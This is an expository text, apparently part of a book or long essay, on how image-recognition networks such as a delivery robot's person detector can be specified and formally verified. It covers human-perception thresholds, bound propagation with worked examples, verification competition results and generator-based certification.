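Labels cover only photographs that somebody has looked at. One way to extend them is to alter a labelled photograph, for example by blurring it or adding frost, and keep the label as long as people would still give it. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for measuring how much an image can be altered before people's decisions change. It states the requirement that if a change to an image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the network's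 either.

They first needed a list of changes that can occur in images from a real camera. They took 50 image distortions from two software collections and checked them against a published list of hazards for computer vision. They kept the 31 that matched a hazard and could vary continuously in strength, and tested eight of these, including blur, frost, noise and changes in brightness and contrast.

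The next problem was a common scale. Brightening helps with a dark photograph and spoils a bright one, so the setting of the brightness control says little about how much harder the picture has become to read. Hu and colleagues use an existing measure of image quality called visual information fidelity, or VIF, which compares an altered image x′ with the original x and is 1 when nothing has been lost. They define the visual change as

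Δ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

and set it to 0 when the change is invisible or improves the image.

About 2,000 people recruited online then looked at original and distorted photographs. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise to stop the viewer from dwelling on the afterimage. The viewer had to choose between "car" and "not car". Each distortion had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people viewed each image, which produced 80,000 answers for the main set of photographs. No viewer saw the same photograph twice, in any version.

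Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point at which viewers became significantly less accurate than on the originals. This is the threshold t. For frost it was 0.84, for noise 0.91 and for random shifts of colour 0.48. A network meets the requirement if its accuracy m on images distorted up to the threshold is no lower than on the originals:

m(distorted images with Δ ≤ t) ≥ m(original images)

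A second requirement is consistency. The network should give distorted images the same answers as their originals as often as it does for barely altered images. Checking this requires no labels, only a threshold for how much an image can be distorted before people's own answers become inconsistent.

None of the 13 networks tested met either requirement with 95 per cent confidence. This result is less serious than it sounds, at least for the networks that work on ordinary photographs. One of them, the widely used ResNet50, was right about 99.53 per cent of the original images and 99.08 per cent of the noisy versions. The estimated drop of 0.45 points had a standard deviation of 0.61 points. To pass, the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less, so with that much scatter ResNet50 would have had to score a full percentage point higher on noisy images than on clean ones. This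 was impossible because its score on clean images was already within half a point of 100 per cent. The networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, lost between 0.8 and 8 points, and the larger losses are real failures.

The robot's manufacturer could run this procedure to replace an engineer's guess about how much frost is reasonable with a measurement. The procedure also covers obvious changes to an image, whereas most earlier work on robustness stayed within changes that people hardly notice. Each distortion requires only 17 minutes of viewing, made up of 5,000 glances of a fifth of a second. The manufacturer would have to collect its own data, though, because Hu and colleagues tested cars rather than people. When they recalculated the curves behind their thresholds from random subsets of the photographs, the results barely changed, but other kinds of images gave different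 thresholds. For frost, the threshold fell from 0.84 on ordinary photographs to 0.61 on CIFAR-10, whose images are closer in size to the robot's.

Passing would not show that the detector finds people, because both requirements only compare the network's results before and after the distortion. A detector that outputs "no person" for every image is perfectly consistent and equally accurate on frosted and clear images. In one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, a network recognises one car in three both before and after a change in brightness, and so satisfies the accuracy requirement. The engineer still needs a separate claim about the original photographs, which depends on the annotators and their rules.

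The procedure also covers only altered versions of photographs in the collection. If the collection contains no wheelchair users, adding frost or blur to its photographs will not produce any. The eight distortions were tested one at a time, but a robot on a winter evening can encounter frost, darkness and blur together.

A standard based on human performance is lenient where people perform badly. If viewers start to miss pedestrians in dark clothes at a certain level of dimness, the requirement stops at that level, and the detector is allowed to miss them too. Hu and colleagues also limit viewing time to a fifth of a second, to make the comparison between human and machine fair. But that fairness doesn't matter to the person in the robot's path, and a manufacturer may well want a detector that keeps working in light where a hurried human fails.

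This requirement is also weaker than the claim the engineer set out to prove. It concerns average accuracy over a range of images, and Hu and colleagues check it by sampling, so it permits a few failures at any level of distortion. The engineer could strengthen it by requiring the answer "person" for *every* distorted version of a labelled photograph with Δ ≤ t. But the threshold is itself an average. A woman in a black coat may be invisible at a brightness that leaves most people easy to see, and the stronger claim would then require the detector to find her in an image where no viewer could. To avoid that, the engineer would have to set a limit for each photograph, low enough that the person in it certainly remains recognisable.

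## Certifying small changes to one labelled image

An engineer can take one photograph that an annotator has labelled "person" and let each pixel value rise or fall by at most a few brightness steps. This is the simplest limit she can set, and if the photograph is clear, nobody would dispute that the changed image still shows the same person. VNN-LIB's bounds were no use for describing P, but they can express this limit exactly.

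### Local robustness

Let x₀ be the photograph, with pixel values scaled so that 0 is the darkest and 1 the brightest. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to any one value. The detector f is locally robust at x₀ if

for all x: (|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i) ⇒ f(x) = f(x₀)

Researchers call the set of images that meet this precondition a ball. They usually write ε as a fraction of 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight of the 255 steps that an ordinary camera records. The changes can differ from pixel to pixel, so the ball includes slightly brighter and darker versions of the photograph as well as every pattern of faint speckle that someone might choose to mislead the detector.

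A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and returns the answer with the highest score. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, write the property in terms of these scores. If i is the answer for x₀, then for every x in the ball and every other answer j,

F(x)ᵢ − F(x)ⱼ > 0

With only two answers, there is only one difference to check. Any lower bound above zero on that difference over the ball is enough, so the verifier doesn't have to compute the exact minimum. Lower bounds can take little compute to find.

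### Bounds worked out by hand

Suppose a camera has just two grey pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the detector is this network:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

score = h₂ − 0.5 · h₁

A positive score means "person". For the photograph (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0.5 and the score is 0.4.

At ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ then lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does h₁. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h₂. The score is lowest when h₂ is small and h₁ is large:

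score ≥ 0.3 − 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.1

This is above zero, so the answer is "person" everywhere in the ball. A few additions are enough to check infinitely many inputs. The method, called interval bound propagation, works the same way through any number of layers.

At ε = 0.18 it fails. Now x₁ lies between 0.42 and 0.78, and x₂ between 0.22 and 0.58, so h₁ ranges from 0 to 0.56 and h₂ from 0.14 to 0.86. The bound is 0.14 − 0.5 · 0.56 = −0.14. This doesn't mean that the detector makes a mistake, because the calculation combines the lowest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.42, with the highest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.78, and the pixel can't have both values at once.

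Linear bound propagation reduces this error by carrying expressions in x₁ and x₂ through the network instead of plain ranges. The unit h₂ is easy, because its input stays positive throughout the ball and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The graph of h₁ has a bend at zero, but between −0.16 and 0.56 it never rises above the straight line joining its end points:

h₁ ≤ 0.778 · (x₁ − x₂ + 0.16)

Putting this into the score gives

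score ≥ 0.611 · x₁ + 1.389 · x₂ − 0.562

The right-hand side is smallest when both pixels are as dark as possible, at (0.42, 0.22), where it is exactly 0. This bound is much better than −0.14 but falls just short, because the score must be positive.

The remaining error comes from replacing the bend with a line, and the verifier can remove it by treating the two sides of the bend separately. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ is x₁ − x₂, and the score is 0.5 · x₁ + 1.5 · x₂ − 0.5. Its lowest value is 0.04, again at (0.42, 0.22). If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is 0 and both pixels are at least 0.42, so the score is at least 0.34. These two cases cover every image in the ball, so the true minimum is 0.04 and the detector is robust at ε = 0.18. This procedure is called branch and bound. It splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again wherever the bound is still too low.

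| Radius ε | Interval bound | Linear bound | True minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| 0.18 | −0.14 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.21 | −0.23 | −0.075 | −0.02 |

In the last row the detector really does fail. The image (0.39, 0.19) is a counterexample, with a score of −0.02.

### Larger networks

Each split fixes the sign of one ReLU unit's input, so a network with n undecided units may need 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues faced the same exponential growth with ACAS Xu. Good bounds reduce the number of cases, because a unit whose input has the same sign throughout the ball needs no split, and the verifier can finish a case as soon as its lower bound is above zero.

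The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs both on a graphics processor. Its developers explain in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues that it improves its bounds by gradient ascent, an automatic search for better settings, and tightens them further using the result of each split. For smaller networks, it can also use a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers.

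The competition also shows how much splitting helps, because one entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately left it out. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, tries a basic and an improved version of linear bounds, and then stops. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. For a set of networks that recognise malicious software, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. For a set of deliberately hard image problems, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 27.

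Another approach, randomised smoothing, doesn't look inside the network at all. The robot makes many noisy copies of each camera image, runs the detector on all of them and takes the majority answer. A small change to the image hardly changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the detector answers "person" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then the majority answer stays "person" for every image within the distance

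R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. This is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Spread evenly over the robot's 8,112 values, it allows each one to change by about 1.6 brightness steps.

Smoothing works for networks of any size, but it gives a weaker certificate. The engineer has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The certificate also applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the detector, so the robot would have to run its detector hundreds or thousands of times per image.

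### The 2026 competition

Researchers usually summarise such proofs by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, none of which is "person", and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

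| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy, % | Certified accuracy, % | Undecided, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

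At 8/255, the verifier certified the standard network on about one test image in three. It ran out of time on very few, so better tools would hardly raise that share. For about a fifth of all test images, the network classifies the photograph correctly but misclassifies some image within eight brightness steps of it. The wide network at 2/255 is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy, and the time limit could account for more than half of the gap.

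Training for certification also lowers accuracy. Networks trained without regard to proofs have exceeded 95 per cent on CIFAR-10 for years, while those certified at 8/255 stay below 58 per cent. If a manufacturer trained the robot's detector this way, it could yield more proofs but miss more people.

The results look better across the competition as a whole. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools, and thirteen competed in 2026. α,β-CROWN came first in both years. It settled 94 per cent of the problems in the main track, but this percentage is a poor guide to how often a verifier would succeed on a new detector, because almost a third of those problems are about classifying sentences and the people who propose problems often remove the easy ones.

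A network's size alone no longer rules out a proof. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these problems allow only one pixel to change, and others allow every value in the image to change. But no tool proved any of the 45 problems about three much smaller networks for German traffic signs, with radii from 1 to 15 brightness steps. The winner found counterexamples for 36 of them. Two of these networks classify over 95 per cent of the German test images correctly, so high accuracy had not made them robust.

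The second-place tool, vibecheck, is largely the work of an AI model. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, scored 2,278.6 points against the winner's 2,344.0, and had no results judged incorrect. On the problems with hidden counterexamples, it found 39 of them and made no false claims. The winner found 45 and had one wrong result.

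This is good evidence that the tool is sound, but not a proof. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require every tool to output a proof that others can check. It would then no longer matter whether a person or an AI model had written the tool.

They also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region, to allow for rounding. So one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample just outside the ball, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie strictly within the stated bounds.

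### Detectors that draw boxes

The 52 × 52 object detector in the competition is the closest match to the robot's. It is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. It divides the image into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, 845 in total. Only one box has to keep detecting the object, which suits a robot that must stop if anybody is in view. The tools had five minutes on average for each of the 72 specifications. α,β-CROWN proved 189 of 272 specifications, counting these and another 200 for two small vision transformers, a newer type of image network. It found no counterexamples. For the transformers, the proposers had already excluded photographs with counterexamples that a standard search could find.

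In *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024) tried to verify a full-sized detector, the medium version of YOLOv5, which has 46 million parameters. They count an object as missed if no box of the right class overlaps enough with the labelled box. They shrank the photographs to 64 × 48 pixels, but every proof attempt still ended in a counterexample or a timeout. In one counterexample, changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 made the detector draw its box in the wrong place. In others, the detector missed objects or reported some that weren't there.

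They had more success after encoding the overlap calculation as extra layers of the network and switching to smaller detectors, one for handwritten digits and one for airport runways. The verifier proved both detectors robust at ε = 0.0001 for the images tested and found counterexamples at 0.01.

These proofs tell the engineer little more than running the detector once on the photograph would. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest step an ordinary camera can record is 1/255, or about 0.004, roughly forty times the proved radius. The ball around a stored photograph therefore contains no other image the camera could record.

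### Light, position and camera movement

Real changes rarely affect each pixel independently. When a lamp dims, the whole image darkens together, and when the robot turns, everything shifts sideways. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, therefore define robustness to a transformation T with adjustable settings d:

for all d in D: f(T_d(x₀)) = f(x₀)

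D is the range of settings the engineer wants to cover. Changes in light have two settings, contrast μ and brightness ν, and each pixel value xᵢ becomes μ · xᵢ + ν. The method also covers shifts and changes of scale. Kouvaros and Lomuscio add the transformation as a layer in front of the network, so that the unknowns are a few settings instead of thousands of pixels. They then convert the combined network into a mixed-integer program. Given enough time, the solver will find a counterexample if there is one. They tested the method on a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

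Reducing the contrast to μ = 0.6 turns the photograph (0.6, 0.4) into (0.36, 0.24), which the two-pixel detector gives a score of 0.04. For any μ between 0.6 and 1, the score is 0.9 · μ − 0.5, which is positive, so the engineer can certify this whole range of contrast. The range includes images in which the first pixel has changed by 0.24. The engineer could not certify a ball of that radius around the photograph, because the detector already has a counterexample at 0.21.

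A ball large enough to include a realistic change in light also includes many unrealistic images. In an example from Kouvaros and Lomuscio, a brightened digit is 17.16 away from the original, and a version covered in random noise is 16.02 away. Any ball centred on the original that contains the brightened digit also contains the noisy version, and they consider it less clear how a network should classify the noisy version.

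Shifting one photograph by a limited amount also avoids the problem with Salay and Czarnecki's one-pixel rule, because the engineer sets the largest shift and can check that the person stays within the image.

Camera movement is harder to model because nearby objects shift more than distant ones and reveal things hidden behind them. A single photograph doesn't contain enough information to compute these changes. MetaRoom, a dataset for indoor robots, instead uses dense three-dimensional scans of rooms to compute what a camera would record at each position. In the competition's version, the networks sort images of 32 × 56 pixels into 20 classes. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 problems, 93 with a proof and 6 with a counterexample.

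The certified movements are tiny, however. Ladner and colleagues give as examples a displacement of 10⁻⁵ metres, or a hundredth of a millimetre, and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. If each proof covered that displacement in both directions, the engineer would need 50,000 proofs to certify one metre of travel along one straight line through one room. The rotation would correspond to about 1/4,600 of a pixel on the robot's camera, assuming a 60-degree field of view.

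Part of the difficulty is that these problems record only the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the camera moves, and let all pixels vary independently between those limits. If the edge of a dark coat in front of a wall crosses a pixel, that pixel's range runs from the colour of the coat to the colour of the wall. Larger movements produce many such pixels, and most combinations of their values are images that no camera position would produce. A proof still covers the real images among them, but a counterexample may be an image the camera could never record. In some other competition problems, a trained generator produces the altered images.

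### The label is an assumption

All these certificates start from a photograph that a person has labelled. The verifier proves that the network gives the same answer for every image in the ball. It doesn't check that the annotator labelled the photograph correctly or that every image in the ball should have that label, and the engineer needs both to conclude that the answer is also correct.

The detector that answers "no person" to every image is perfectly consistent under frost and blur. It is also locally robust at every photograph and every radius, because f(x) always equals f(x₀). No detector can be more robust, even though this one fails to detect every person it is shown.

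Certified accuracy is a better measure because it requires the answer to match the label, but it depends on the mix of test images. If 95 per cent of the robot's test photographs show empty corridors, the detector that always answers "no person" has a certified accuracy of 95 per cent overall and zero on the photographs of people. An inspector should therefore ask for a separate figure for photographs of people.

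### How many images the balls reach

At 8/255, each of the 8,112 values can take at most 17 settings, from eight steps down to eight steps up. A single certificate therefore covers a ball of at most 17^8,112 images, or about 10^9,981. That is at most one in 10^9,554 of the 10^19,536 possible images. A million such certificates would cover at most 10^9,987 images.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because almost all of those possible images are static that the robot will never encounter. A more useful measure is how many new camera images fall inside a ball around an old one. Geng and colleagues measured the distances between MNIST images of the same handwritten digit and found that even the closest pairs were considerably farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius used in the 2021 competition. Even if a verifier certified the balls around all the training images, they would cover 0 per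 cent of the test images.

One of their examples shows why a larger radius doesn't solve the problem. For one test image of the digit 1, the closest training image is 0.53 away, or 135 brightness steps. But the network classifies an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 away from it, as an 8. A ball around the training image large enough to reach the test image would include this mistake, so the verifier would reject it.

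These distances are large because a big enough change in a single pixel puts an image outside the ball. If a woman in a dark coat takes a small step in front of a white wall, a pixel at the edge of her coat can turn from nearly black to nearly white. The next frame from the robot's camera may then lie outside the ball around the previous one, even though the two look almost the same. Handwritten digits are an extreme case because most of their pixels are either black or white. Colour photographs with soft edges may be closer together, but eight brightness steps is still a small allowance for someone walking.

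Geng and colleagues call certifying balls around labelled examples "data as specification". They compare it to overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. Their alternative defines the set of inputs by the pattern of active units inside the network, so the definition comes from the network itself.

### When a ball is too large

A more robust network would allow larger balls, but no amount of training can make them arbitrarily large. Suppose the robot takes one photograph of an empty corridor and another with somebody standing in it, and no pixel value differs by more than 16 steps between the two. The image halfway between them is within eight steps of both. At a radius of 8/255 it belongs to both balls, so the two certificates together require the detector to answer both "person" and "no person" for the same image, which is impossible. In general,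 if two images with different labels are a distance d apart, no detector can be correct and robust on both at a radius of d/2 or more.

This matters mainly in the dark, since in good light people usually differ from their background by far more than 16 steps somewhere in the image. If a photograph shows a person in an unlit corridor and no value in it is higher than 8, the ball of radius 8/255 around it contains the completely black image. Local robustness would then require the detector to answer "person" for that black image, which contradicts the earlier requirement that it answer "no person" when all values lie between 0 and 5. The engineer has to reduce the radius for dark photographs, and deciding by how much again means deciding what belongs to P.

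### Failures that robustness rules out

Local robustness is still useful despite these objections. If the photograph clearly shows a person and the ball is small, every image in the ball belongs to P under any sensible definition, so a detector that satisfies the full claim must be robust on that ball. A counterexample to robustness therefore refutes the full claim, although a proof of robustness doesn't establish it. The engineer can check a counterexample without a definition of P by looking at the altered image and confirming that the person is still there.

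Such failures can occur in practice because cameras add noise, compression changes pixel values slightly, and two programs may shrink the same photograph slightly differently. Someone with access to the image data could also choose the changes deliberately. Testing random noise can't rule out a deliberate attack, because the harmful combinations may be very rare among 10^9,981 images. A proof rules out all of them. It doesn't cover an attacker who puts a sticker on a wall or coat, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

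The engineer can also use bounds on images that nobody has labelled. Computing interval bounds takes about as much work as running the detector a few times, so the robot could do it for each new camera image. If the bounds fail to show that the answer is stable, the robot could slow down or stop. This check doesn't depend on the new image being close to any training photograph, so the finding about MNIST doesn't apply to it. But a stable answer can still be wrong. For example, a detector may answer "no person" for an image of someone in a wheelchair, with a large enough margin that the bounds show the same answer throughout the ball.

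## Using a trained image generator as the definition

Balls around labelled photographs contain few new images, so some researchers certify a network over images that a second neural network produces. *Generate and Verify* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) gives the correct classification of pedestrians as an example of a property that nobody can specify formally. It replaces the set of real images with the set of images that a trained generator can produce, which can be described exactly.

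### From images to a few numbers

A generator G takes a short list of numbers z and returns an image. Some of these numbers are scene parameters chosen by the developers, such as the distance to a person. Others are latent numbers, which have no meaning fixed in advance. Training uses them for whatever else varies between the images. If Z is the set of allowed lists, the claim

for all x in P: f(x) = person

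becomes

for all z in Z: f(G(z)) = person

G outputs images in the format that f takes, so the engineer can feed G's output into f and give the two to a verifier as a single network. This combined network has a handful of inputs instead of 8,112, and its precondition is a lower and an upper bound on each input, as it was for ACAS Xu.

For the delivery robot, she would proceed like this:

1. Choose the scene parameters, for example the distance to the person, their direction and the brightness of the lobby.
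2. Collect images labelled with these numbers, and train G to reproduce each image from its numbers.
3. Join G to the detector.
4. Set bounds for every input, and cut the resulting region into small cells.
5. Run the verifier on each cell.

A counterexample is a list such as "3.2 metres, 10 degrees to the left, dim", which G turns into an image she can look at. For the second claim, about images without people, she would also need a generator of empty scenes.

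The two-pixel detector can serve as an example again. Its score is h₂ − 0.5 · h₁, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), and a positive score means "person". Suppose somebody in a pale coat steps from the left of the view to the middle while s goes from 0 to 1, and a generator has learned to draw this as

G(s) = (0.75 − 0.3 · s, 0.15 + 0.3 · s)

Then h₁ is 0.6 − 0.6 · s and h₂ is always 0.4, so the score is 0.1 + 0.3 · s. This is positive for every s between 0 and 1, which proves the claim.

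Bounding the two pixels separately would have failed. Over the same range, x₁ lies between 0.45 and 0.75 and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.45. These bounds allow the image (0.45, 0.15), which has a score of −0.05. G never produces that image, because its two pixels always add up to 0.9. The MetaRoom problems let every pixel vary independently, so they lose this kind of relationship between pixels.

If the same person wore a dark coat, the camera might record (0.35, 0.15). That image has a score of −0.1, so the detector would miss them. The proof is still valid because this generator produces only pale coats.

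### Distance to a lane marking

Serrano and colleagues tried the method on a network that estimates how far a car is from a lane marking. Their scene parameters were the distance d and the car's angle θ to the line. The network had to satisfy

|f(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres

for every d and θ in the region.

They recorded 10,000 images in AirSim, a driving simulator, and reduced them to 16 × 16 pixels in black and white. Both networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 units in the generator and one in the distance network. Their verifier was dReal, a general-purpose solver that can handle smooth curves as well as ReLU units. They divided the region into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by 0.6 degrees.

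In a second experiment, they put a gap of varying width into the line in about half of the training images, without telling the generator how wide the gap was. They used a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each image into a latent number and the generator rebuilds the image from that number, d and θ. They had to keep the encoder small, because otherwise the latent number also carried information about the car's position, and changing the number changed more than the gap.

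| Experiment | Cells | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbroken line | 400 | 218 | 56 | 126 |
| Line with a gap | 242 | 89 | 88 | 65 |

The first experiment took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at once. Its counterexamples clustered close to the line at negative angles and about three metres from it at positive angles. A developer can use this to collect more training images for those positions.

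The second experiment used a tolerance of 0.5 for distances from 0.75 to 1 metre. If that tolerance is in metres, as in the first experiment, a network that always output 0.875 metres would have passed in every cell. The trained network failed in 36 per cent of them. An inspector shown a map of proved cells should therefore compare the tolerance with the range of correct answers.

### Steering an aircraft along a runway

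A proof about single images doesn't establish that a vehicle is safe. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a generator to prove a requirement on a whole aircraft. (Guy Katz, who developed Reluplex, is a different researcher.) The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A network looks at each image and estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, and the steering angle is

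φ = −0.74 · p − 0.44 · θ

They trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, to stand in for the camera. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other: a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. Here the "real" images were 10,000 pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway, taken from the flight simulator X-Plane.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes how the problem had to be simplified before a verifier could handle it. The original images were 200 × 360 pixels in colour (216,000 numbers), but the network received 8 × 16 grey pixels (128 numbers). A simpler network, trained to imitate the GAN's generator, then replaced the generator.

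The joined network has four inputs: p, θ, and two latent numbers for everything else that varied, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Sydney Katz and colleagues divided the range of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle that any allowed latent numbers could produce. From these angles, the researchers worked out which cells the aircraft could reach at each successive step.

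The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which probably don't have enough time to turn. If the initial heading error is under 10 degrees, the aircraft gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

One candidate generator produced only images of the gaps between the dashes. This is a common failure of GANs called mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator they chose produced odd artefacts when either latent number was close to −1 or 1, so they restricted both numbers to the range from −0.8 to 0.8. This removed 36 per cent of the latent region, based on people's judgement that some of the images were unconvincing.

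They also measured how much of the training data the generator could reproduce. For each training image o with position and heading s, they looked for the closest image that the generator can draw:

distance(o) = minimum over z of ‖o − G(z, s)‖

A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from black to white. In the worst case for the generator they chose, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. But the distances were measured on the generator's training images, so they don't measure how well it would do on new ones. The proof also covers only this stretch of runway as the simulator showed it. They left other weather and times of day to future work.

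### Learned changes to a labelled photograph

Drawing a whole scene is harder than altering a photograph that already exists. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train a generator to make a given photograph x₀ foggier, blurrier or brighter, and then ask a verifier to prove

for all z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ: f(G(x₀, μ(x₀) + z · σ(x₀))) = label of x₀

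Here μ and σ are networks that supply a typical latent value for this photograph and the spread around it. The radius δ limits how far z can be from the typical value. If the photograph shows a woman in a wheelchair, G doesn't have to be able to draw wheelchairs, because the photograph already contains one. But the proof only covers people who appear in existing photographs.

Wu and colleagues took the first 100 test images that a network classified correctly and counted how many the verifier could certify. These are some of their results, for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10):

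| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Photographs, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows are hard to compare because δ is not measured in degrees or metres of visibility. Wu and colleagues note that the same δ allows different amounts of change for different images and different generators. An inspector who reads a fog certificate at δ = 0.2 therefore can't tell how thick the fog was.

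The term "real-world" in the title is also too strong for these experiments, because a program produced the altered training images. For brightness or contrast, the engineer could put the formula itself in front of the detector, as Kouvaros and Lomuscio did. A learned generator would be more useful for changes without a formula, such as frost on the robot's lens. She could photograph the same lobby through a clean lens and a frosted one and train G on the pairs.

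The main technical advance concerns the generator's last layer, which usually uses an S-shaped curve to keep each pixel value within range. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 such curves, and straight lines fit them badly. The method starts with a rough straight-line bound for each curve. If the verifier reports a counterexample that the actual network doesn't produce, the method adds a bent line that rules it out and runs the verifier again. The average provable δ was at most about a tenth higher than with an ordinary branch-and-bound search.

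How the network was trained made a larger difference. At δ = 0.1, a network trained on digits in the usual way could be certified on 62.4 per cent of test cases, while one trained on generated variations of the digits could be certified on 86.6 per cent. The second network's accuracy on unaltered digits was only 0.7 percentage points lower.

### What current tools can settle

Three sets of problems in the 2026 competition consist of generators joined to other networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the two older sets are no longer difficult for the best tools. In LinearizeNN, which uses the four-input taxiing network, tools must determine whether the output stays within a band around a linear approximation. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. The other older set, dist_shift, contains the slanted digits of Wu and colleagues. Six tools solved all 72 of its problems, proving 64 and finding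 counterexamples for 8.

The third set, cGAN, comes closest to the robot's task. Its generators draw the view from a car with another vehicle at a given distance ahead. Each generator takes five inputs, the distance and four latent numbers for the surroundings, and produces images 32 or 64 pixels on a side. The largest of the joined networks has 68 million parameters. The set has 21 problems, with an average of about 17 minutes allowed for each. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each settled 20, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

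In these problems, the network that estimates distance from the image is the GAN's own discriminator, which was trained alongside the generator. A proof shows that the two networks agree on the distance for the given inputs. They could both treat a vehicle at 12 metres as one at 10 metres and still agree. A counterexample shows a disagreement, but someone has to look at the image to find out which network is wrong.

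A related benchmark, from Cai and colleagues, includes the car's brakes. As the car approaches a stationary obstacle, a network estimates the distance from 32 × 32 images, and the car has to stop in time. The states to check are combinations of distance and speed, divided into 10,000 cells. The GAN for grey images left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) settled all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

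The verification problem for the colour-image GAN didn't fit into the processor's memory, so the researchers replaced the GAN with a smaller generator of their own, which has 29,000 parameters instead of 3.86 million. After 550 hours they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 had not yet been analysed, and the researchers expect the complete job to take about 3,600 hours.

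These figures for colour images also depend on a change to the network being verified. The original distance network uses attention, which verifiers still bound poorly, and Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network. In a separate comparison of about ten hours per network, their method proved 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with a full-sized attention network. But the convolutional network's average error was 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the attention network. A manufacturer who picks the network that is easier to verify may therefore be picking the less accurate one.

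### People the generator never draws

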